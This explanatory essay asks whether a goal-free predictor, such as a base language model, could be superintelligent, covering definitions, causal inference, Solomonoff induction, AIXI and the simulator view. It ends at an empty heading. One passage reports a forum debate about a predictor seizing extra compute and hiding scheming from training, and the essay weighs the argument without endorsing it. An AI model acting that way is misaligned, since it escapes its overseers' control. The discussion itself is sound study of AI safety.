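# Superintelligence without goals: predictive models, causal understanding and planning

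## What superintelligence, prediction and causal understanding mean

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect far above the best human minds in nearly all cognitive domains. Writers often picture it as an agent, a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. But the language models behind current AI systems are first trained only to predict text. Given part of a text, they output probabilities for what comes next. Suppose engineers extended this kind of training much further and produced a machine that answers every factual question in medicine, physics or law better than any expert, but has no goals and is indifferent to what people do with its answers. Would that machine be superintelligent?

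Whether a superintelligence can exist without goals depends partly on what "superintelligence" means. It also depends on whether a machine can learn cause and effect from records of the world, and on what happens when people ask it for plans instead of facts.

### Cognitive performance and success at goals

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Wikipedia quotes him as defining a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes humans in cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". In October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The text they signed, the Future of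 Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, similarly defines the term as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, uses the looser "most" in place of "essentially all".

Under all of these definitions, a machine qualifies by how well it performs cognitive tasks, whether or not it wants anything. Answering hard questions and drawing up plans are both cognitive tasks, so the choice between "most" and "essentially all" matters. A machine that beat every expert on matters of fact but gave poor advice on how to halve a city's road deaths might meet the "most" definition and fail the "essentially all" one.

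Planning is prominent in Bostrom's account of intelligence, which *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) takes to be "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) argues that Bostrom's later book moves between this notion and two others: the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, and a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness. Distinguishing these notions is useful here because a pure predictor could be superhuman at prediction while its skill at planning and means-ends reasoning remained unclear.

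The same essay raises a difficulty for the broadest reading. Human cognitive abilities include pondering moral dilemmas and criticising one's own goals, and a machine without goals has none to criticise. It might still predict, better than any biographer could, what a particular person would conclude from such reflection. That would probably satisfy a definition of superintelligence that covers "virtually all domains", but perhaps not one that covers "all".

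Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not settle the matter either. It holds that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. But the thesis is about agents that have goals, so it does not cover a system without any.

The other family of definitions measures intelligence by success. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for common features in ten definitions by psychologists. The definitions treat intelligence as a property of an individual dealing with an environment. They connect it with some kind of success or profit, which implies a goal, and they stress learning, which implies that the individual does not fully know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter summarized these features as follows: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They expressed this mathematically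 as a sum of expected rewards over all computable environments, weighted toward simpler ones.

They did consider intelligence without an objective, but set it aside. They allowed that an agent could perhaps be intelligent in some abstract sense without applying its intelligence to anything, but argued that nobody could observe this intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. This argument works against a mind that stays silent but has little force against a machine that answers questions, since anyone can check the answers, and the answers may matter a great deal to a hospital or an engineering firm.

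Legg and Hutter's other objection is harder to meet. They consider tests that only require prediction too limited, because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". For example, some intelligence tests give a sequence to continue, such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. Legg and Hutter call such environments passive because the guess has no effect on what comes next. In one of their other examples, a player at a playground slide can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a larger one on the way down. A good predictor could forecast the results of both choices exactly, but someone or something would still have to choose the climb to get the larger reward.

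Even so, their formal definition does not require the machine to want the reward. It treats an agent as any rule that turns a history of observations and rewards into an output, and the goal lies in the reward signal that the environment sends. How the agent works inside makes no difference to its score. A system without desires could therefore score very highly if its outputs, taken as actions, happened to earn a lot of reward. A system that could only forecast would do well in guessing games but badly wherever actions change what happens next, because it would lack good actions, not because it lacked desires.

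Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, tries to bring the two families together. Chen compares six candidate definitions: IQ tests, complex problem solving, the pursuit of reward, adaptation to an environment, efficient learning, and predictive ability. Chen rates predictive ability highly because it explains a lot and researchers can test it in both humans and machines. But Chen thinks it leaves out how predictions lead to behaviour and benefit, and so adds the ability to gain from one's predictions. On this account, the question-answering machine has a good part of intelligence, possibly most of it, but lacks the rest unless its users' gains count as its own.

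Chen borrows a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that definitions of this kind can be more or less satisfactory for some purpose but not strictly right or wrong. Carnap's example was the word "fish", which covered whales and seals until zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that served them better. Similarly, a definition of superintelligence by cognitive performance is more useful for asking whether a system without goals could be superintelligent, because a definition that includes success at goals partly decides the answer in advance. What such a machine could do remains an open question under either definition.

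### How a predictor learns

A predictor is a system that uses what it has seen to output a probability for something it has not seen. Engineers commonly build one by supervised learning, which means training it on a fixed set of examples with given answers. For instance, a neural network might receive an X-ray image and output a probability for each possible diagnosis. The training program looks up the correct diagnosis, computes a penalty, and slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. It repeats this process over a very large number of images.

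The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. With natural logarithms, a network that gave the right diagnosis a probability of 70% incurs a penalty of about 0.36, and one that gave it 1% incurs about 4.6. Confident mistakes are therefore penalized heavily, but so is constant hedging to a lesser degree, and the average penalty is lowest when the stated probabilities match how often things occur.

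Predicting the next word of existing text is a form of supervised learning in which the text itself supplies the answers, so nobody has to label anything. The training program hides the rest of a sentence, takes the model's probabilities for the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or part of one), and compares them with the word the author wrote. A language model that has gone through only this stage is called a base model. Developers usually train it further before the public uses it. Instruction tuning is more supervised learning, on examples of requests paired with good replies. Reinforcement learning instead makes the model more likely to produce outputs that led to higher reward.

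Next-word training and reinforcement learning differ in what a model's output can affect. In next-word training, the text already exists, and the probabilities the model outputs don't change the next word or the rest of the page. The procedure therefore can't favour an output for its effects. In reinforcement learning, the output comes first and the reward depends on what follows. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, therefore find no explicit maximising of reward in predictive training, but they do not conclude that it is harmless. Most of the text was written by humans, who have goals, and a model that learns to continue their writing learns to continue the pursuit of those goals in text.

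This becomes visible when the predictor runs in a loop. A program picks a word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next word. A predictor used this way is a simulator, which generates a process such as a conversation or a court hearing one step at a time. A character who appears in the run is called a simulacrum and may have all sorts of goals, but whether the model itself has any is a separate question.

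Using predictions to produce output can make a system very capable. Legg and Hutter discuss a proposal by Mahoney to measure machine intelligence by how well a program compresses text, a task mathematically equivalent to predicting it. A machine that predicted human dialogue extremely well could tell which replies a human would probably give, which is what it would need to pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person through typed conversation. Legg and Hutter also thought it unclear whether a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose artificial intelligence, and that doubt is still reasonable.

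### Agency in degrees

There are many intermediate cases between a system that only predicts and a full agent. In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, who work with Yoshua Bengio at the research organisation LawZero, divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and treat each as a matter of degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. Fornasiere and colleagues compare a weighing scale, which can only show a weight, with a chess robot that moves its pieces and a language model that, once connected to the internet, can write emails, search databases and run programs. Bengio and colleagues give the extreme example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. The example is somewhat idealised, since many people with the condition can still move their eyes, and at least one has dictated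 a book that way. Affordances are therefore a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues note that even an AI system confined to an isolated computer has some, because it interacts with its operators. The machine that answers every factual question also has some. If governments and doctors follow its answers, those answers have large effects, whether or not the machine aims at them.

Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, since it favours winning over losing. A classifier trained with the logarithmic penalty does not, according to Fornasiere and colleagues, because its training only fits it to observations. Counting errors on one class double, however, introduces a preference. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant, and 10% of the tumours in a certain kind of scan are. With the ordinary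 penalty, the best output for those scans is 10%. With double weight on malignant cases, it rises to about 18%. A clinic may have excellent reasons to want this, but the output now combines an estimate of the probability with a judgement that a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm.

The third component, intelligence, covers learning, memory, reasoning and the efficient use of knowledge. It does not include goals, so LawZero's notion of intelligence is close to the definitions based on cognitive performance. It also allows for a system that is highly intelligent but has almost no goal-directedness. LawZero's proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to be such a system, with limited affordances as well.

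A base model is hard to classify. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a language model trained on human text is, as a predictive model, not goal-directed relative to its training corpus. The qualification about the corpus matters because a model trained only on sales letters would predict sales letters faithfully, yet its output would push products at every opportunity, a preference introduced by the choice of data.

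Goals can also come in later. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change a model's parameters in ways that favour certain outcomes. Scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and carries out its outputs, can add a goal without changing the parameters. Bengio and colleagues describe how a developer can write a goal into the input text at each turn, so that the model outputs what a human with that goal would presumably have written. The same network can therefore be a plain predictor in one use and the working part of an agent in another, so whether it is an agent depends partly on how people are using it.

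### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

Many factual questions are about causes. A medical expert has to say both which patients tend to recover and what a treatment does, so a machine that could answer only the first question would not be better than every expert. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question. The first, observing, is about what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. The second, intervening, is about what will happen if someone sets a variable from outside, which Pearl writes do(X = x), instead of observing the value it happens to take. The third, imagining otherwise, is about what would have happened in a known case if something had been different.

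A small example shows how far apart the levels can be. Half of the patients with some illness have it severely and half mildly. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe patients, 50% recover with the treatment and 40% without it; among mild patients, 90% and 80%. For 1,000 patients the hospital's records look like this:

| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered |
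|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

A predictor trained on these records, and given only whether a patient received the treatment, should output a 58% chance of recovery for a treated patient and 72% for an untreated one. Both figures are correct, and they are the best possible predictions for patients when doctors have already decided whom to treat. An insurer could use them to forecast next month's recoveries at the same hospital.

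Someone who read them as advice would go badly wrong. If severity is the only thing that affects both who gets treated and who recovers, treating everyone would cure 250 of the severe patients and 450 of the mild ones, or 70% in all. Treating no one would leave 200 and 400 to recover, or 60%. The treatment helps by ten percentage points, although the treated patients in the records do fourteen points worse than the rest. Severity is a confounder, a common cause that links treatment with poor recovery. In symbols:

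P(recovery | treated) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

P(recovery | do(treated)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

Both lines use the same recovery rates and differ only in the weights. The upper line uses the shares of severe and mild cases among the patients whom doctors chose to treat, and the lower line uses their shares among all patients.

To make the correction, one has to know how severe each case was and that severity is the factor to correct for. Suppose the files list only treatment and recovery. Suppose also that a second hospital assigns the treatment by coin toss, and that the treatment there really is harmful, so that 58% of patients recover with it and 72% without it. The recovery rates in the two hospitals' files would be identical, and a predictor trained on either set would learn the same thing. Neither a larger predictor nor more patients would reveal that the first hospital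 should treat everybody and the second nobody. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at the level above.

Questions at the third level require still more knowledge. One example is whether a severely ill woman who received the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it. Of every 100 severe patients, 50 recover with the treatment and 40 without. If the treatment never harms anyone, 40 would recover either way and 10 recover only because of it, so the chance that she would have recovered anyway is 40 in 50, or 80%. But the same rates would also fit a treatment that cures 50 patients who would otherwise have stayed ill and keeps ill another 40 who would have recovered on their own. In that case her chance is zero. Even an experiment that established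 both recovery rates with certainty would leave every value between 0 and 80% possible. Narrowing the range requires some knowledge of how the treatment works in the body.

A system that predicts observations well may therefore be unable to answer a question that any competent trial would settle, and a trial may leave open a question that a physiologist could answer. But human writing contains far more than hospital tables. It includes reports of trials, physiology textbooks, and many arguments about what would have happened otherwise. It is not obvious how much of this knowledge a system can acquire by learning to predict the text.

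Is prediction enough to far outperform the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains? Can a predictor have causal knowledge, so that its answers stay right when someone changes the world from outside? And what changes when people ask a predictor for plans, since a plan is a forecast they intend to act on?

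## An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a way to predict sequences that assumes very little about where they come from. His method, Solomonoff induction, needs unlimited computing power, so no machine can carry it out. It is useful as a limiting case because if a predictor with unlimited time and memory were still not superintelligent, a smaller and slower one wouldn't be either.

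### Every program that fits the data

Write everything observed so far as a string of bits, x. Any computer program whose output begins with x is a possible explanation of the data. Solomonoff gave each such program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of hitting on the program by tossing a coin for each of its bits. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then the share of the total weight that belongs to programs whose next output is 1:

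M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

P(next bit is 1, given x) = M(x followed by 1) / M(x)

Suppose the data are 010101 and, on some simple machine, only three programs fit:

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 forever | 5 bits | 8/256 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then only 0s | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0 |
| Print 010101, then only 1s | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 |

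The total weight is 10/256, of which 9/256 belongs to programs that print 0 next, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 90%. If the next digit is 0, the program that switches to 1s drops out. Of the other two, "repeat 01" now prints a 1 and has eight ninths of the remaining weight, so the predictor gives 1 a probability of about 89%. On a universal machine, which can run any program, there are always other programs that match the sequence so far but break the pattern later. These programs are longer because they have to specify where the break comes, and their combined share of the weight keeps shrinking.

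Random data needs slightly different treatment, because no short program prints the results of a thousand coin tosses. A short program can, however, state the probability of heads on each toss. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains, Solomonoff's sum amounts to Bayesian reasoning over all computable probability rules. Simple rules start with more weight, and each rule then gains or loses weight according to how probable it made the data.

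In 1978 Solomonoff proved that these predictions converge to the true probabilities. If a computable rule μ generates the data, possibly with some randomness, the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over the whole infinite sequence, have an expected total of at most about 0.35 × K(μ). Here K(μ) is the rule's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. For a rule that fits into 1,000 bits, this means that on average at most about 35,000 predictions can be off by more than ten percentage points. If the rule involves no randomness, the predictor makes at most about 1.4 wrong guesses per bit of the program that generates the sequence, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

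The theorem assumes that some computable rule generates the data and will continue to do so. It guarantees only the true probabilities, so the predictor still gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads. It also covers only predictions of what comes next in the sequence the predictor has been receiving. Unlimited computing power would therefore not help it tell apart the two hospitals in the previous section, whose files show identical recovery rates.

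It is unclear how far the result carries over to machines that people could build. Program length depends on the programming language, but the usual reply is that predictors based on different languages eventually agree, given enough data. M also cannot be computed, and the usual reply is that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these two replies are incompatible because the computable approximations do not always converge.

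Every computable predictor has a related weakness. For any predictor that a real computer can run, there is a program that runs it on the bits so far and then prints whichever bit it rated less likely. The predictor will never give the next bit of this sequence more than a 50% chance, however much of the sequence it has processed. Solomonoff's ideal predictor would learn the sequence, because a computable rule generates it. Real predictors can be excellent on many kinds of data, but none can learn every computable sequence as the ideal one can.

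### What AIXI adds to the predictor

Nothing in M ranks futures by desirability. Some of the programs in the sum may describe people who want things, as a history book does, but each program's weight depends only on its length and whether it fits the data.

Marcus Hutter added a goal in 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, takes turns with an environment. At each step it outputs an action a and receives a percept x, which includes a reward r. It chooses its action at step k by looking ahead to some final step m:

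action = argmax over a_k, Σ over x_k, … max over a_m, Σ over x_m, of (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ 2^(−length of q)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over all programs q that would output these percepts in response to these actions. This is Solomonoff's predictor with the actions added as an input. The bracket, r_k + … + r_m, is the goal. The alternating "max" and "Σ" search through all possible futures, taking the best action wherever the agent has a choice and averaging over percepts wherever the environment responds. Without the bracket and the "max" steps, AIXI would be a pure predictor. It would still forecast the rewards, since they are part of the percepts, but it would not choose actions to increase them.

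*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) writes the reward as a separate function of the percepts, so the goal can change while the predictor stays the same. Suppose an agent has one move left and can pull either of two levers. The predictor gives a lamp a 90% chance of turning green if the agent pulls the left lever and a 30% chance if it pulls the right one. Otherwise the lamp turns red. If green earns a reward of 1 and red earns nothing, the agent pulls left, for an expected reward of 0.9 instead of 0.3. If only red earns the reward, the forecasts are the same but the agent pulls right, for an expected reward of 0.7 instead of 0.1.

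Unlike a passive predictor, the agent can act to get information it lacks. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that AIXI explores without any special instruction. An action that reduces its uncertainty about the environment often leads to more reward later, so the search picks that action. AIXI stops exploring once further knowledge would not increase its reward.

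But AIXI may never recover from a bad choice of programming language, whereas the predictor eventually succeeds even with a terrible one, because the data keep coming whatever it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", an initial weighting under which the agent is nearly certain that it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary course of action. The agent then never departs from that course, so it never observes anything that would correct the mistake.

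### The predictor's score

AIXI is also the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which the previous section gave in words. Written out, it is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule that turns its history into an action. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ, where the total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, on which this weighting is based.

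A bare predictor has no score. It turns a history into probabilities, and the formula needs something that turns a history into actions.

The missing piece is easy to supply for some environments, because a prediction task can be an environment. In an example that Legg and Hutter call the Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and zero and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. A predictor that has learned these probabilities, together with the rule "guess the most probable number", always guesses one head and earns 50 cents a round on average, the most any player can expect.

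That short rule contains the goal. If a correct guess of two heads paid five dollars instead of one, guessing two heads would earn 1.25 dollars a round on average, and the old rule would be poor even though the predictor's probabilities were still exactly right. In environments where actions change what happens next, as on the playground slide, guessing rules do not help at all. A predictor with a guessing rule would score far below AIXI but still far above a chess computer, which Legg and Hutter rate very low because it can do only one thing.

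If a superintelligence is something that far outperforms humans on most cognitive tasks, I think the ideal predictor counts as one, as long as people present the tasks as sequences to continue. Given the measurement logs of every chemistry laboratory, it would eventually forecast the next reading as well as someone who knew the rule behind the readings, so no chemist could keep beating it. The choice of sequence matters, though, because a predictor given chemists' exam papers would forecast their mistakes as accurately as their correct answers.

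If the definition requires skill at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, the predictor alone probably doesn't meet it, because nothing in M selects one plan over another. It has the first of Bostrom's three skills, prediction, to the highest possible degree, but it lacks the part of AIXI that provides the other two, planning and means-ends reasoning.

The ideal predictor also fails to qualify as superintelligent under definitions based on success. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score as an informal guide and require a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts in virtually all domains of human activity. An example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. This requirement excludes systems such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go. The ideal predictor is not narrow in that sense,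 since it can forecast data on any subject, but it performs only one kind of task. Genewein and colleagues also report recent theoretical work that moves most of AIXI's difficult work into the predictor, but their recipe for a general agent still adds explicit planning and decision-making. The predictor would be the largest part of such a superintelligence, and perhaps the hardest to build, but it would not be superintelligent by itself.

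### Whether strong thinking needs goals

The ideal predictor runs every program. A real machine has to choose which hypotheses to try, how long to spend on each, and when to stop and answer. Perhaps it cannot choose well without goals. If so, the ideal predictor is a misleading guide to real machines, since it can do without goals only because it has infinite time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of superintelligence, responded in a 2008 essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, to people who proposed an "oracle", an AI that would only answer questions and so would not need any goals. He argued that such an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". It has to plan how to acquire knowledge, find an answer among all possible responses and improve its own code, and in each case only a tiny fraction of the possibilities would work. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook this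 because answering questions feels effortless. Someone who says "7:30" when asked for the time does not seem to be pursuing anything, but the answer depends on a brain adapted to answering and on a watch that the person went out and bought.

The essayist Gwern Branwen gives more technical examples in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Neural networks improved when researchers let them concentrate their computation on the relevant parts of the input. Branwen concludes that a system that can choose its data and computations will learn and infer better than one that cannot. He adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so the best agent is never worse at inference than the best pure predictor. That seems right, but a predictor could be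 worse at inference than the best agent and still far better than any human, and people could choose experiments for it.

The usual reply is that choosing computations does not require preferences about the world. Branwen himself quotes Holden Karnofsky's version, which uses Google Maps as an example. The program considers many routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. It carries out a search, but it has no goal that tricking a driver into taking the route would serve. Karnofsky considered it a category error to describe such software as wanting something.

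We can test the reply on Levin's universal search, a method that makes no choices. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) presents it as a way to approximate Solomonoff induction. It divides computing time among all programs by a fixed rule, giving each a share roughly proportional to 2^(−length). A finite machine can therefore approximate the ideal predictor without a goal, but it would be uselessly slow. A program of 100 bits would get about one part in 2^100 of the time, so giving it one second would take some 4 × 10^22 years. Genewein and colleagues point out more generally that brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, and that progress comes from searching more efficiently. Yudkowsky and Branwen are therefore right that a strong finite predictor needs something to steer its computation.

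However, the steering can happen earlier. Yudkowsky's watch is highly optimized but has no goals, because the watchmaker did the optimizing. Similarly, a training program can adjust a neural network until it carries out useful computations, and the finished network then runs them in the same order for every input. Genewein and colleagues argue that training on prediction could in principle approach the universal limit, given a large enough network and a powerful enough training method. They do not claim that current systems are close.

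Some systems direct their own computation as they work. For example, numerical integration estimates the area under a curve by sampling its height at many points, and an adaptive program samples more densely wherever its estimated error is large. The program chooses its next step based on the result it expects, so it is an agent in a minimal sense. But it compares only sizes of error in one calculation, and its only actions are choices of where to sample. It would not buy a faster computer even if that reduced the error, because its calculations include neither computers nor purchases. So the reply holds for controllers like this one, which can be very good at directing computation without having any preference about the world.

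A controller with wide knowledge and many options is a harder case. A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, argues that an advanced predictor already makes thousands of decisions per second about which inputs to attend to and which computations to prioritize, and that training has shaped all of these decisions to serve accurate prediction. If the predictor becomes able to break into the computer it runs on and take more processing power, the author expects it to use that ability for the same purpose. The author concedes that this does not follow logically and calls it a default assumption.

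A commenter on the post objected that training would weaken any part of a model that gave up accuracy for influence. The author replied that a system too weak to scheme behaves just like a harmless one, and that a system strong enough to scheme would hide it, so training might never have anything to correct. The commenter then asked why training should produce a schemer in particular. A system that predicted well during training and sought power afterwards would fit the training data perfectly, but so would one that predicted well and then crashed, which nobody expects to happen. The commenter also thought that a half-formed schemer would sometimes wrongly conclude that training was over and give up accuracy for influence, and that training would then weaken whatever had caused the error.

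Neither offered a proof or an experiment, but I find the commenter's question the stronger point. The objection shows that a powerful finite predictor must contain a search that aims at something, but it gives only a weak reason to expect that aim to spread from the calculation to the computer and the people around it. How much freedom the search needs probably depends on the subject. Forecasting tides needs hardly any, but forecasting what a mathematician will write after a month's work on an open problem may require doing most of what the mathematician does, including deciding which ideas to pursue. A designer could allow the controller to allocate processor time and nothing else, but nobody knows whether a predictor with such a narrow controller could forecast the mathematician's work.

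## A language model as a simulator of text

Language models are the most general predictors that engineers have built. Developers train a base model on text about nearly every subject, so the same network gives probabilities for the next word of a recipe, a court judgment or a proof. How intelligent such a model could become depends on how well it can predict and on the text a program generates from its predictions. That text can be much less impressive than the predictions themselves.

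Earlier writing on superintelligence mostly pictured an agent whose goal explains its behaviour. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus, who had spent long hours generating text with GPT-3, thought this picture didn't fit the model, which OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-3 could write the words of a smuggler planning a route, then those of the customs officer who stops him, and showed no preference for either.

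### From predictor to simulator

Next-word training penalizes each prediction separately. Any knowledge that makes the next word easier to guess lowers the penalty, including knowledge of grammar, knowledge of geography and a good idea of who is writing. The next word sometimes depends on somebody's goal, as when a general in a history book gives an order, but often it doesn't, as when it is the year in a date. The people in the text want incompatible things and make mistakes in pursuing them, and training rewards a model for predicting those mistakes too.

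A model that gives probabilities for single words also gives a probability for every whole text, because the probabilities multiply:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ given w₁) × … × P(wₙ given w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a story has reached "The guard heard a noise and", and the model gives "turned" a probability of 60%. After "turned", it gives "around" 90%. A program that draws each word according to these probabilities will write "turned around" in 54% of its runs. If all the model's probabilities are correct, the program will produce quarrels, escape plans and every other continuation as often as human authors would after the same opening. This is what janus meant by a simulator. The text so far is the state of the simulation, and the model gives the rule for moving from one state to the next.

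The thesis doesn't require the network to contain a picture of the prison and move it forward in time, though some readers took the word "simulator" to mean this. What a network represents internally is a separate question, which researchers have studied in networks trained on game moves and planetary orbits.

Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which apply equally to a burglar and the lock he is picking. Similarly, when a model writes a story about a prisoner trying to talk his way past a guard, it produces both characters' words. If such stories usually end with the prisoner's capture, the prisoner will probably fail, however cleverly he talks. Janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" claims more generally that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own ability.

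The essay also gives a reason to doubt that the model has a goal of its own. An agent that valued correct predictions would want easier texts to predict and would resist being switched off. Next-word training encourages neither, because it can't favour an output for its effects. A network might still acquire a goal that the training did not specifically reward. Simulacra can also do harm even if the network has no goal. If a program sends the emails that a simulated fraudster writes, the victims still lose their money.

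*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) stresses the difference between training a model on existing text and running it on its own output, including its mistakes. If each word has a 1% chance of being one no competent author would write, about 63% of 100-word runs contain at least one such word. A good model may recover, since authors also correct themselves in writing, but small prediction errors can become large ones in a long simulation.

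### Whether human text sets a ceiling

If a researcher gives a base model the words "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is", the most likely continuations are what people would write next. Since nobody knows of a cure, that might be a hopeful paragraph about a drug trial or a statement that no cure exists. On this view, a model of human text can only predict what humans would say, and further training makes its predictions more accurate.

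Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replied that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it did. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. A pupil with a calculator can pick 83 and 97, multiply them and type "8051, 83, 97". Because 8051 comes first, a model predicting the line has to factor it to predict 83.

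A predictor that knows only that the smaller prime comes first can rule out all primes above the square root of 8051. That leaves 24 candidates, and if it gives each the same probability, its penalty is about 3.2. A predictor that can factor 8051 incurs almost no penalty. If the primes have several hundred digits each, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but no publicly known method would let ordinary computers factor the product within a human lifetime. Next-word training would still reward any progress toward factoring it.

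Yudkowsky uses the example to show that the writer's intelligence does not limit what the training rewards. He does not expect language models to factor such numbers. The results section of a scientific paper is a more useful case. The scientists learned the result by running the experiment, but a model given only the methods needs to know enough chemistry or biology to work it out.

The Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* responds to people who dismiss language models as mere next-word predictors. It argues that a human brain predicts the next piece of sensory data in the same sense that a language model predicts the next word. Describing either as a predictor explains little about the thinking involved.

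Several reviewers of Yudkowsky's post accepted his conclusion but not all of his reasoning. He had claimed as a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. One commenter answered that we can compare the difficulty of such tasks only if we specify how well each must be done. Predicting the signals in a human retina well enough to function as a person is plainly easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but predicting the internet badly is easy. Another accepted that we can infer little from the lowest possible penalty about the penalty a particular network can reach. In reply, Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, that training continues to reward improvement beyond the human level.

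That narrower claim is right, but it leaves open how far any network will get. Janus named two possible obstacles. Some predictions may be too hard for networks of the current kind to learn, and for others the text may contain too little information. Another obstacle is that training lowers the average penalty over all words, so it gives little weight to a skill that helps with very few of them. If one word in a million is an experimental result that only a superhuman chemist could foresee, and superhuman chemistry cuts the penalty on that word by 3, the average falls by three millionths. Much of a good model's remaining penalty probably comes from choices that no intelligence could foresee, such as the name a novelist gives a minor character.

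### What a model can compute and what it writes

The arguments about Alzheimer's disease and prime numbers are compatible, because the first is about what a model outputs and the second is about what it can compute. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress playing a careless person. To play the part well, she has to predict the person's mistakes and make them, even though she would not make them herself. If a prompt shows a forum thread in which everybody factors numbers wrongly, the best prediction is another wrong answer, even if the network could find the correct factors, 83 and 97.

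*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* ends by denying that language models are simulators. A commenter replied that people use "GPT" for two things, and that "simulator" is the right word for one of them. A network on its own only predicts the next word, while the same network run in a loop generates a process. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Yudkowsky's point about intelligence applies to the network and janus's point about goals applies to the characters in the process.

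To get a correct answer from a base model, the user has to write a prompt that the correct answer is likely to follow. OpenAI's researchers did this with GPT-3 by putting a list of correctly answered questions before the new one. Writing such a prompt is much harder when the user wants a cure that nobody has found. The user could write the title of a review article from 2045 announcing the cure, but in the training data such titles would occur only in fiction, satire and fraud, so an accurate predictor might continue with fiction. Labelling training texts by their source might reduce this problem, and the Scientist AI proposal builds on that idea.

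Computing time is another limit, because a typical language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word. No prompt can make it do years of research in one step. A long simulation can do more because the text can hold intermediate results. Janus therefore recommended prompts that start a process of inquiry over prompts that ask for the answer at once. A simulated research team could get further than a single sentence, but it would have no laboratory and its early mistakes would stay in the text.

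### People against models at guessing the next word

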